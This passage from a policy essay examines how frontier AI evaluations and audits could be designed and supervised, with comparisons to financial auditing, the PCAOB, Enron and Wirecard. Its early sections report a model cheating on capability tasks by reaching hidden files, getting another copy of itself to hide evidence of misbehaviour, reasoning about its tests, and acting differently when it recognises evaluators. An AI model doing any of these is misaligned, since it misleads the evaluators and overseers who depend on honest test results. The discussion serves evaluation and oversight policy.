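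None of the three methods of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as intended, but it may understate what the model could do if it followed the rules. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding a way into hidden files is itself a worrying skill.

METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be the best available, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an independent measurement, because it relies on the developer's own numbers and assumes that Sol didn't break the trend.

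Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would be exempt if officials counted its cheating as failure, since even the top of the interval is 40 hours, but it would need a licence if they discarded the cheating attempts from the same test runs. Counting cheating as failure, which is the usual method, would also give developers a reason not to train their models to stop cheating, because doing so might raise the score above 50 hours.

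Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having a regulator set the tasks, harness and scoring rules before the test, and by requiring evaluators to publish the result under each reasonable treatment of cheating. If those results fell on different sides of the threshold, lawmakers could require the developer to treat the model as above it until better tests showed which side it was on. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, but it would follow the California panel's approach of making companies prove that they comply. The regulator would still need to update the rules regularly, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

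Computing power is a cruder guide to danger, but a developer can at least calculate it without deciding what counts as cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. The models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason at greater length and more critically, when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory.

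Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer visibly do this. So an evaluator who finds no mention of testing in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the model was unaware of the test. The experiment shows that models can behave differently with the people most likely to be testing them, but it doesn't show that they hide dangerous behaviour from evaluators.

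METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that such behaviour was fairly easy to see. METR argued that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

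This argument makes it hard to say what evidence would count against a model, since both visible misbehaviour and its absence could have an innocent or a sinister explanation. METR therefore looks at the developer's practices. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of models, sharing incidents, and not penalising bad intentions in the model's written reasoning, since penalties might teach the model to hide them. METR says that checking whether later models have learned to evade monitoring takes deep access to internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

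Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that checking random interactions doesn't help anticipate new problems. He is right that samples of past use can't replace tests for new dangers, but they would show whether the model behaves differently with customers than with evaluators. Privacy is a practical obstacle to this sampling. METR's terms at Anthropic, for instance, exclude customer data.

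### Tasks that are too easy or too tidy

A set of tasks measures a model's limits only if the model fails some of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say that it was better than earlier models but not how much better. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Tasks can also be too hard, because two models that both score zero may differ in how much they would help a beginner.

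*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title ends with the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The longer tasks extend the scale, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them, so the time horizon depends partly on those estimates being right.

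METR's earlier tasks had clear goals and answers that were easy to check, but a lot of real work has neither. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

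A high score on tasks where success is easy to check may overstate how well a model can run a research programme, which also requires judgement. The score is a better guide to hacking ability, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and the model can keep trying until it does. Lawmakers shouldn't assume that a model with poor judgement is safe for every purpose.

### When a changed model needs another test

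Developers often change a model after an evaluator has tested it. In November 2025 METR had to decide how far its earlier finding about GPT-5 applied to a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had found that further incremental development was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. It judged that the new model was an incremental development, because nothing that mattered to risk had changed in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. METR also measured the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which it found was on trend.

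Regulators could turn this reasoning into rules that say in advance what a change requires:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a large amount of further training | The full evaluation |
| Minor further training | The tests whose earlier results were closest to a danger threshold |
| New tools, internet access, longer running time or many copies working together | Ability tests with the new arrangement, even if the model itself is the same |
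| A different filter, or release to a wider group of users | Attacks on the safeguards |
| A serious incident or a newly discovered jailbreak | Tests of that weakness and close variations of it |
| No change for six months | Key ability tests, with the best current elicitation methods |

The last rule is necessary because people keep finding better ways to use an old model. Six months is a guess, and a regulator could shorten it if testers kept finding new abilities when they retested models.

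Tarn should compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation. If it compared each version only with the previous one, it could call eight successive 10 percent increases in a score minor, even though together they would more than double it. Tarn should also have to report each change to its evaluator and explain why it considers the change minor, because avoiding a retest saves a developer time and money. The same safeguards should apply to the EU code's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

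Rules triggered by a model's release would miss models that a company uses only internally. METR instead used a fixed period in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between 16 February and 16 March, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. How often to repeat such an exercise depends on how fast models improve. On the faster trend of recent years, time horizons have doubled about every four months, so a yearly check could find a model with eight times the time horizon of the one tested the year before.

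### Conclusions that current tests can support

Tests are best at showing that a model can do something. If Tarn's model takes over the test network in 7 of 20 attempts, Tarn can dispute how closely that network resembles a hospital's, but not whether the model has the skill.

Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one. It is fairly convincing when skilled testers used good tools, the model failed well short of the danger point, and its score had stopped rising. Osier could then say that this version, with these tools, is unlikely to enable the attack in the scenario. It couldn't say that no jailbreak exists, that the model will behave the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, or that the next version will be equally limited. Current tests also can't give a reliable probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how often real events will resemble the test scenarios.

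Evaluators can also find the evidence for a claim inadequate without finding the claim false. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR said in its original review that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included a rating for flaws serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with a key conclusion, but METR didn't use it. A regulator that could record only a pass or a fail would lose this distinction.

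### What a second evaluator would add

A second evaluator could rerun the same tests or design its own. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors who rerun tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It also says agreement between independent groups using different methods strengthens confidence in the result.

Suppose two evaluators each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. But if half of that 30 percent comes from a shared cause, such as Tarn giving both a version that performs worse than the real one, both will miss it about 18 percent of the time. Adding more evaluators could not reduce the figure below 15 percent unless someone fixed the shared problem.

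Few organisations can do this work, so a regulator might reserve full second evaluations for the most capable models and for results near a threshold. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so others can judge the quality of their work, which would cost much less than a full repeat.

When two evaluators disagree about what a model can do, averaging their results would understate its ability. If Osier's rival gets Tarn's model to solve four intrusion tasks and Osier gets it to solve thirteen without cheating, the model can solve at least thirteen.

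## Reporting the findings and deciding what follows from them

Osier, the imaginary evaluator, has found that Tarn's model can solve thirteen intrusion tasks. Osier now has to report the result in a form that readers can act on. Tarn, an official and a hospital that uses the model each need something different from the report.

### The forms a conclusion can take

Financial auditors choose among four opinions. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair in all important respects. The choice among the other three depends on whether the auditor found errors or lacked evidence, and on how far the problem spreads.

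| | The problem is confined to one area | The problem affects the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion: fair, except for the error | Adverse opinion: not fair |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion: fair, except for what the auditor couldn't check | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

Osier might give a qualified opinion if Tarn had missed one of twelve required tests, and an adverse one if Tarn routinely released models untested. The EU's platform audits don't make this distinction, and call both isolated and general failures "negative". If Tarn had deleted its logs, Osier would have to refuse an opinion. The law should treat that refusal as seriously as an adverse opinion. Otherwise, a developer whose records showed serious failures could benefit from destroying them.

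A graded score would let customers compare developers and see whether Tarn had improved. But an average can hide a serious failure, because excellent paperwork might make up for a missing test. Separate scores with a minimum for each would avoid this. A score also differs from an assurance level, which grades how much the auditor could find out, so Tarn could score badly in a very thorough audit.

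An auditor can also report findings without a verdict. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed something close to this in a policy framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. An evaluator would publish a review of the developer's own risk report, covering whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. This format preserves the distinction between a false claim and an unsupported one, but officials can't easily base a fine on it. A report could combine a formal opinion on whether Tarn followed the rules with an unscored discussion of how dangerous its models are.

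### When a missed test is material

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by someone who relies on the report. Accountants often start from a threshold, such as 5 percent of pre-tax profit, so an error of $5 million would be material at a company that earned $100 million before tax. They also count some smaller errors as material, such as one that turns a loss into a profit.

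Illinois auditors will have to report "material deviations". A missed safety test has no dollar value, so the nearest equivalent is to ask whether the result could have changed the decision to release the model. Suppose Tarn skips a fifty-question test of help with biological weapons, and its safety committee must review any model that scores 40 or more. The previous model scored 31. Over the last five releases the score rose by 2, 4, 5, 9 and 11 points, and two of those increases would have taken the new model to 40 or more. Five releases are a small sample, but a chance of roughly 40 percent is too high to ignore. If the previous model had scored 12, none of those increases would have brought the new one near 40, and the auditor might reasonably call the omission minor.

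If Tarn ran the test a week after release and got a good result, that would be reassuring about the model but not about Tarn, which released it without knowing the result. Similarly, under American auditing rules, a company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a material error, even if no error has occurred. Osier should also add up small omissions, since five missed minor tests may show that nobody is checking.

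Tarn shouldn't set the threshold itself. A regulator could presume that any skipped test for a catastrophic risk is material and require the auditor to explain in writing any decision that it isn't.

### What the public takes an opinion to mean

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit opinion means and what the public thinks it means. A company can report its finances honestly and go bankrupt the next month, but many people take a clean audit opinion as a sign that the company is healthy and free of fraud.

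The gap would probably be wider for AI, because a bare statement that Tarn "substantially complied" with its own framework is easy to mistake for a finding that its models are safe. A better opinion would include the limits of the audit alongside the verdict: "Tarn ran 11 of the 12 tests its framework requires. We did not assess whether those tests are adequate." In Illinois, the developer publishes the summary that most people will read, so lawmakers could require that summary to quote the auditor's conclusion in full.

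Clearer wording doesn't excuse poor work. If the public expects an auditor to notice that a test never ran, the public is right.

### Consequences for the developer

Publishing a bad finding is the easiest response. It works if customers, insurers or investors care about the problem and have an alternative to Tarn. A repair deadline suits faults, such as incomplete records, that Tarn can fix while customers keep using the model, but someone has to check that Tarn has fixed them.

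Penalties can follow even where no AI law requires an audit. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on the state's general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants. The total would be about $400,000 if a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each defendant, but it could instead count, for example, the number of people misled. The state is also seeking the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and orders to stop the practices, which would probably matter much more to OpenAI.

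A certifier can withdraw a certificate without going to court. Losing the certificate hurts Tarn only if customers, insurers or the law require it. Hospitals that have already built the model into their systems may keep using it.

A bar on release can prevent the harm, so the main disputes are over who can order it and on what proof. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want such a power. The FRONTIER Act in the House would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

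Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for the order, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has a stake in that clause, because federal export restrictions cut off access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July. Requiring a court order protects a company from an arbitrary decision, but the model may stay in use while the judge decides. California's panel would have a shutdown order take effect at once and a court review it afterwards.

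### Approval before release or disclosure

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective. Without that evidence, the medicine stays off the market, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts, but it doesn't have to persuade a regulator that the shares are a good investment, because investors use the accounts to judge that for themselves.

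Disclosure works reasonably well when the people who read the report are the ones who would be harmed. If a law firm reads that Tarn's model often misquotes contracts, it can buy a different one. But someone who catches an engineered disease never chose Tarn's model, and reading the audit report wouldn't have protected them. This is the best argument for requiring approval where a model could cause a catastrophe.

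Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in June 2026. In an essay that the Assembly Committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and said the government should block or reverse their release if they don't meet high safety standards. In 2024, though, Anthropic had said it wasn't obvious what kind of testing regime would be appropriate. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is much weaker than the essay, because the government would have to show a judge that the model was an imminent danger, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe.

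The drawback of requiring approval is delay. Suppose a week's delay costs Tarn and its customers $100 million, and an accident would cost $50 billion. A week-long test is worth waiting for if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the accident. If the worst plausible accident would cost only $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 5. Requiring approval therefore makes sense for a few very capable models but would be wasteful for most others.

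Approval also relies on good tests. Medical trials measure what happens to patients, while an AI evaluator has to infer the risk of rare disasters from artificial tasks. Officials may also become too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never hear about a useful model they delayed.

### SB 813 and lawsuits against audited developers

Lawmakers can also reward audited developers by protecting them in court. California tried several versions of this in SB 813 before settling on a much weaker one.

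The March 2025 version would have created private certifiers chosen by the Attorney General. If one of them had certified a model before it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

The case for the shield was that companies would need a reason to volunteer. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, certification was optional, and developers who met the standards would get legal protection in return. Academic supporters argued that AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies and that the bill would give companies legal clarity. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was also favourable, but warned against deciding too early who should certify that companies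 were making a good-faith effort.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called the protection "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis also warned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for risks, and that competing certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of those certifiers.

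Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so had an interest in preserving their claims, made the strongest objection. A developer that followed a good safety standard can already ask a court to consider that in its defence, so the shield would make the most difference when the standard was poor.

McNerney then agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person produced admissible evidence and the court found that it showed otherwise. This compromise kept some reward for certification without blocking well-supported claims. But someone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might not have changed many cases.

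By January 2026 the Senate floor analysis no longer listed liability protection among the bill's provisions. The trade group TechNet complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives", though it had also opposed the bill when liability protection provided a strong incentive.

Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, the fact that someone has done an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable either. Tarn could therefore tell a jury that it had hired Osier, and the injured person could reply that Osier never tested the feature that caused the harm. The clause mentions only the fact of an audit, so whether the jury also heard the findings would presumably depend on the ordinary rules of evidence.

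Suppose Tarn expects to pay $20 million a year in claims and an audit costs $1 million. If the audit gave Tarn a complete defence, it would save far more than it cost. Under the enacted rule, the audit pays for itself only if it reduces those claims by at least 5 percent. That incentive is weak, but the enacted rule is better while nobody knows how well AI audits predict harm. A state that wants every large developer to have an audit can require one without taking away injured people's claims.

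### Who sees the full report

The public needs to know the verdict, the method and what the auditor couldn't check. To judge whether Tarn has fixed its filter, officials may also need the forty prompts that got through it, so they should get a fuller version of the report.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why officials want unredacted material. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but admitted to more than 80 when speaking to investigators. In its complaint, the state also says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the state. No court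 has tested the allegations, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident. But officials can't judge whether a company had a good reason to leave something out if they see only what it published.

Giving officials copies of the full report creates more targets for thieves, and staff may write less down if they expect a prosecutor to read it. Officials could instead read the most dangerous passages in a secure room without taking copies. Anthropic's June framework has another useful safeguard. The evaluator sees the unredacted risk report and states publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they matter.

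The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish periodic summaries of combined audit findings. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary would either leave readers unsure which company had failed or make it obvious. A customer would learn more from a separate, edited report on each company.

Companies that fear damaging findings may seek narrower audits. In a voluntary audit, Tarn could leave biological misuse out of the contract. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps many communications with lawyers out of court. Tarn's lawyers could commission a private rehearsal of the audit before Osier arrived. The rehearsal would be useful if Tarn then fixed the faults, but harmful if the lawyers used the results to steer Osier away from them.

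Lawmakers can set a minimum scope and require auditors to list everything they left out. They can also reward candour. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days, corrects it promptly and meets certain other conditions. A similar rule for AI could reduce Tarn's penalty without reducing what it owes anyone it has injured.

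### A test skipped two days before release

Suppose Osier is working at Tarn on a Tuesday, two days before a release, and finds that nobody has run the five-day biological misuse test that Tarn's framework requires. A manager cancelled it to free up computers and meant to run it the following week.

| | Voluntary | Disclosure | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to know before release | Whoever the contract names at Tarn | Tarn | Tarn and the regulator |
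| Who can stop the release | Tarn | Tarn | Tarn or the regulator |
| When the public learns | Perhaps never | Probably months later | When the regulator explains its decision |

**Voluntary.** Osier reports the finding to its contact at Tarn and asks for the board to be told. Tarn can delay the release or go ahead. If the contract makes the finding confidential, Osier can't warn officials or customers. It could resign, but outsiders would learn little if it couldn't explain why. A Tarn employee might go to the authorities instead. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's panel wants to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors. Depending on the wording, that might cover Osier's staff too. If Tarn had told the public that it always ran the test, the Attorney General could later sue it for deception.

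**Disclosure.** Under a law like the one in Illinois, Tarn can still release the model on Thursday. It has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with the model, so a careful reader might notice that the biology result is missing. Tarn couldn't invent one without breaking the law again. The missed test probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, so nobody would have to report it to the emergency agency. If Osier finished its report two months later and Tarn took the full 30 days to publish it, the public would read about the omission three months after the release. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty, and customers could leave. Even this outcome requires some luck, because an auditor who comes once a year will seldom be on site in the relevant week.

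**Approval.** Osier tells Tarn and the regulator that the test is missing, and the release can't go ahead because the application is incomplete. Tarn runs the test from Wednesday to Sunday. Officials read the result by the following Wednesday, and if it is good, Tarn releases the model a week late. The regulator should have fixed the minimum test in advance, because Tarn would be tempted to squeeze a shorter one into the two days it had left. If Osier was wrong, perhaps because another team had run the test under a different name, Tarn would need an official who could settle the matter that day.

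Emergency powers alone wouldn't stop this release. Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. According to UA.News, the shutdown power proposed in California would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. Osier has no such evidence, because the test that might have supplied it never ran. To stop the release, the law would have to make a missing test result sufficient reason to delay it.

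## Supervising the auditors

A rule that lets a missing test result alone delay a release works only if somebody reports that the test is missing. Osier, the imaginary evaluator, might overlook it or agree to keep quiet. An accreditation body examines Osier's methods and sometimes watches it work. A supervisor also reviews audits Osier has already signed and punishes it for bad ones. The United States has had a public supervisor for company auditors for more than twenty years.

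### From peer review to public oversight

Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves. The profession wrote its own auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work every three years.

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. About a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed its work and given it a clean report. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients. WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, had meanwhile admitted that it had disguised $3.8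 billion of ordinary expenses as investments.

Some of Andersen's staff had the skill to see the problem. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis, who now heads the American audit supervisor, recalls the criticism that Andersen's partners had strong financial incentives of their own and its local offices had become too independent. Even when people at the firm knew the right accounting answer, nothing ensured that it prevailed. Logothetis sees a similar failure in the audit of Adelphia, a cable company. The auditor allegedly flagged the audit as risky and brought in a special partner to review it, but the review didn't change the outcome.

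Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which passed the Senate without a vote against it. The Act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years. It also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's executives, to hire the auditor. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC appoints the Board's five members, exactly two of whom must be certified accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

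### The Board's work and funding

An accounting firm must register with the Board before it can audit a company whose shares trade in the United States. The Board writes the standards for those audits, subject to the SEC's approval, and inspects the firms' work. It can also fine firms and individual accountants, and bar them from auditing public companies.

Most of the Board's money comes from a levy on public companies and securities brokers. The SEC (2026) approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million. A company owes the levy whichever auditor it hires, so it can't use the money to reward leniency. The SEC has far more influence over the Board, because it chooses the members and approves the budget each year.

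### How inspectors re-examine an audit

Every year the Board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. In 2025 its inspectors examined 64 of Deloitte's audits. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), they chose 48 because of their risk, 12 at random and 4 to look into particular topics, such as work that Deloitte sent to offshore centres.

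The inspectors read part of the auditor's file rather than repeating the audit. They usually choose the parts where mistakes are most likely or would matter most, and judge whether the file contains enough evidence to support the opinion the auditor signed. They looked at how Deloitte had checked revenue in 51 of the 64 audits. In one of them, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its sales.

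The firm can respond to each finding and has 30 days to submit a challenge to the draft report to the Board. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The public report identifies the client only by a letter and an industry.

The PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problem to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* describes this secrecy as an incentive to make real improvements. In March 2026, the PCAOB published more of one firm's report because the firm hadn't dealt with certain problems in time.

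### What the deficiency rates measure

The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
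| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8 percent in 2025. The rate was 12 percent in 2020 and rose to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

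A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. Inspectors found three deficient audits at Deloitte, and none led the client to correct its accounts or Deloitte to revise its opinion. Inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are right, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public statements. Even if the file is complete, the accounts may be wrong, because the company may have forged documents in it.

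The rates also don't apply to a firm's audits in general, because inspectors mostly pick risky ones. All three of Deloitte's deficient audits came from the risky group. None of the 12 randomly selected audits was deficient, but by the method used earlier for Tarn's filter, 12 clean results are compatible with a true deficiency rate of up to 22 percent.

The Big Four's sudden improvement in 2025 has made some people suspicious. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the Board for 12 years, puts the odds that it was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. An AI model did the calculation and he checked it. The figure is strong evidence against luck only if inspectors chose audits the same way in both years, and the Board warns that its mix of audits changes.

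EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the Board or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected. He notes that the Board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025 but released them over nine weeks in 2026. He admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which suggests that audit quality or the Board's strictness changed across the industry, more than that the four largest firms received a favour. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so a supervisor of AI auditors should publish its selection method and the number of findings it withdraws after an objection.

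### Whether inspection improves audits

The effect of inspections is hard to separate from that of the other reforms in 2002. *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett) uses differences in when the new regime reached each company, which depended on when its financial year ended, who audited it and when inspectors visited that auditor. If one company came under the regime in spring and a similar one in autumn, the researchers could compare investors' reactions to the two companies' earnings in between.

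When a company reports unexpectedly high profits, its share price should rise more if investors believe the figures. The study found that prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the regime applied. The difference was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation but not that the effect was large. This is good evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but their trust could have been misplaced, because share prices don't show directly whether auditors found more errors.

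The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied the audits themselves. Some countries refused to let the Board inspect their auditors, so he could compare foreign auditors that inspectors could visit with those they couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or had weak financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but this comparison comes closer to measuring what auditors do.

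Oversight also drove firms out of the business. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 Act. Those that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail. Part of the benefit of oversight may therefore have come from removing poor auditors. That would be harder in AI because there are few evaluators to replace them.

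Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman were more critical of the Board's reports. They found that firms didn't noticeably gain clients after good inspection reports or lose them after bad ones, and that the public had learned more from the old peer reviews, which disclosed weaknesses in quality control. This suggests that a supervisor can't count on customers to punish a poor auditor. Inspections may still improve audits, since a firm may change its work to avoid a bad finding.

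Together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that inspections improved financial auditing. They don't show how many frauds inspections prevented, or whether the benefit was worth the cost to smaller companies.

### The Board's position since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Board and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate removed the provision, but the SEC could still change the Board through its existing powers. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the members. It chose Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chairman, and cut the 2026 budget by 9.4 percent. The Board has approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year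 strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

The Board also brought fewer disciplinary actions in 2025, 37 compared with 51 the year before, and its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It had completed most of the 2025 cases before Williams left.

The SEC is building its own group to investigate auditors, which may take the lead from the Board, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). One argument for this is that the Board must keep its cases secret until a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, says firms therefore drag cases out to delay publicity. If an AI law copied that secrecy rule, a customer might not learn that an evaluation was careless until after the developer had retired the model.

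Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on a firm's quality control and use individual audits to check how it works in practice. He argues that a few files, which the Board doesn't select as a statistical sample, reveal little about how a whole firm operates. That is true, but a firm can have good procedures on paper and still sign bad audits, as the allegations about Adelphia suggest. In June 2026 the Board also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. That outside evaluation becomes more valuable if inspectors rely more on firms' quality control.

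An AI supervisor would face similar political pressure, since it would oversee audits of a few companies that presidents and governors want to please. Lawmakers could protect it by setting its levy with a formula, so that cutting its income would take a new law, and by giving its members staggered fixed terms. These protections would also make it harder to fix a supervisor that wasted money or did its job badly.

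### Wirecard

Germany already had a public body for supervising auditors when Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main share index, admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard itself, instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to hold there.

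Germany had divided supervision among several bodies. The auditor oversight body, APAS, supervised EY, while a private panel with about 15 staff checked companies' accounts. In February 2019, after the Financial Times published allegations of fraud, the financial regulator BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard. The panel hadn't finished when the company failed. BaFin had meanwhile banned investors for two months from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists.

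The head of APAS bought Wirecard shares in April 2020, while his office was looking into EY's audits, and later lost his job over it. In 2023, nearly three years after Wirecard collapsed, APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors.

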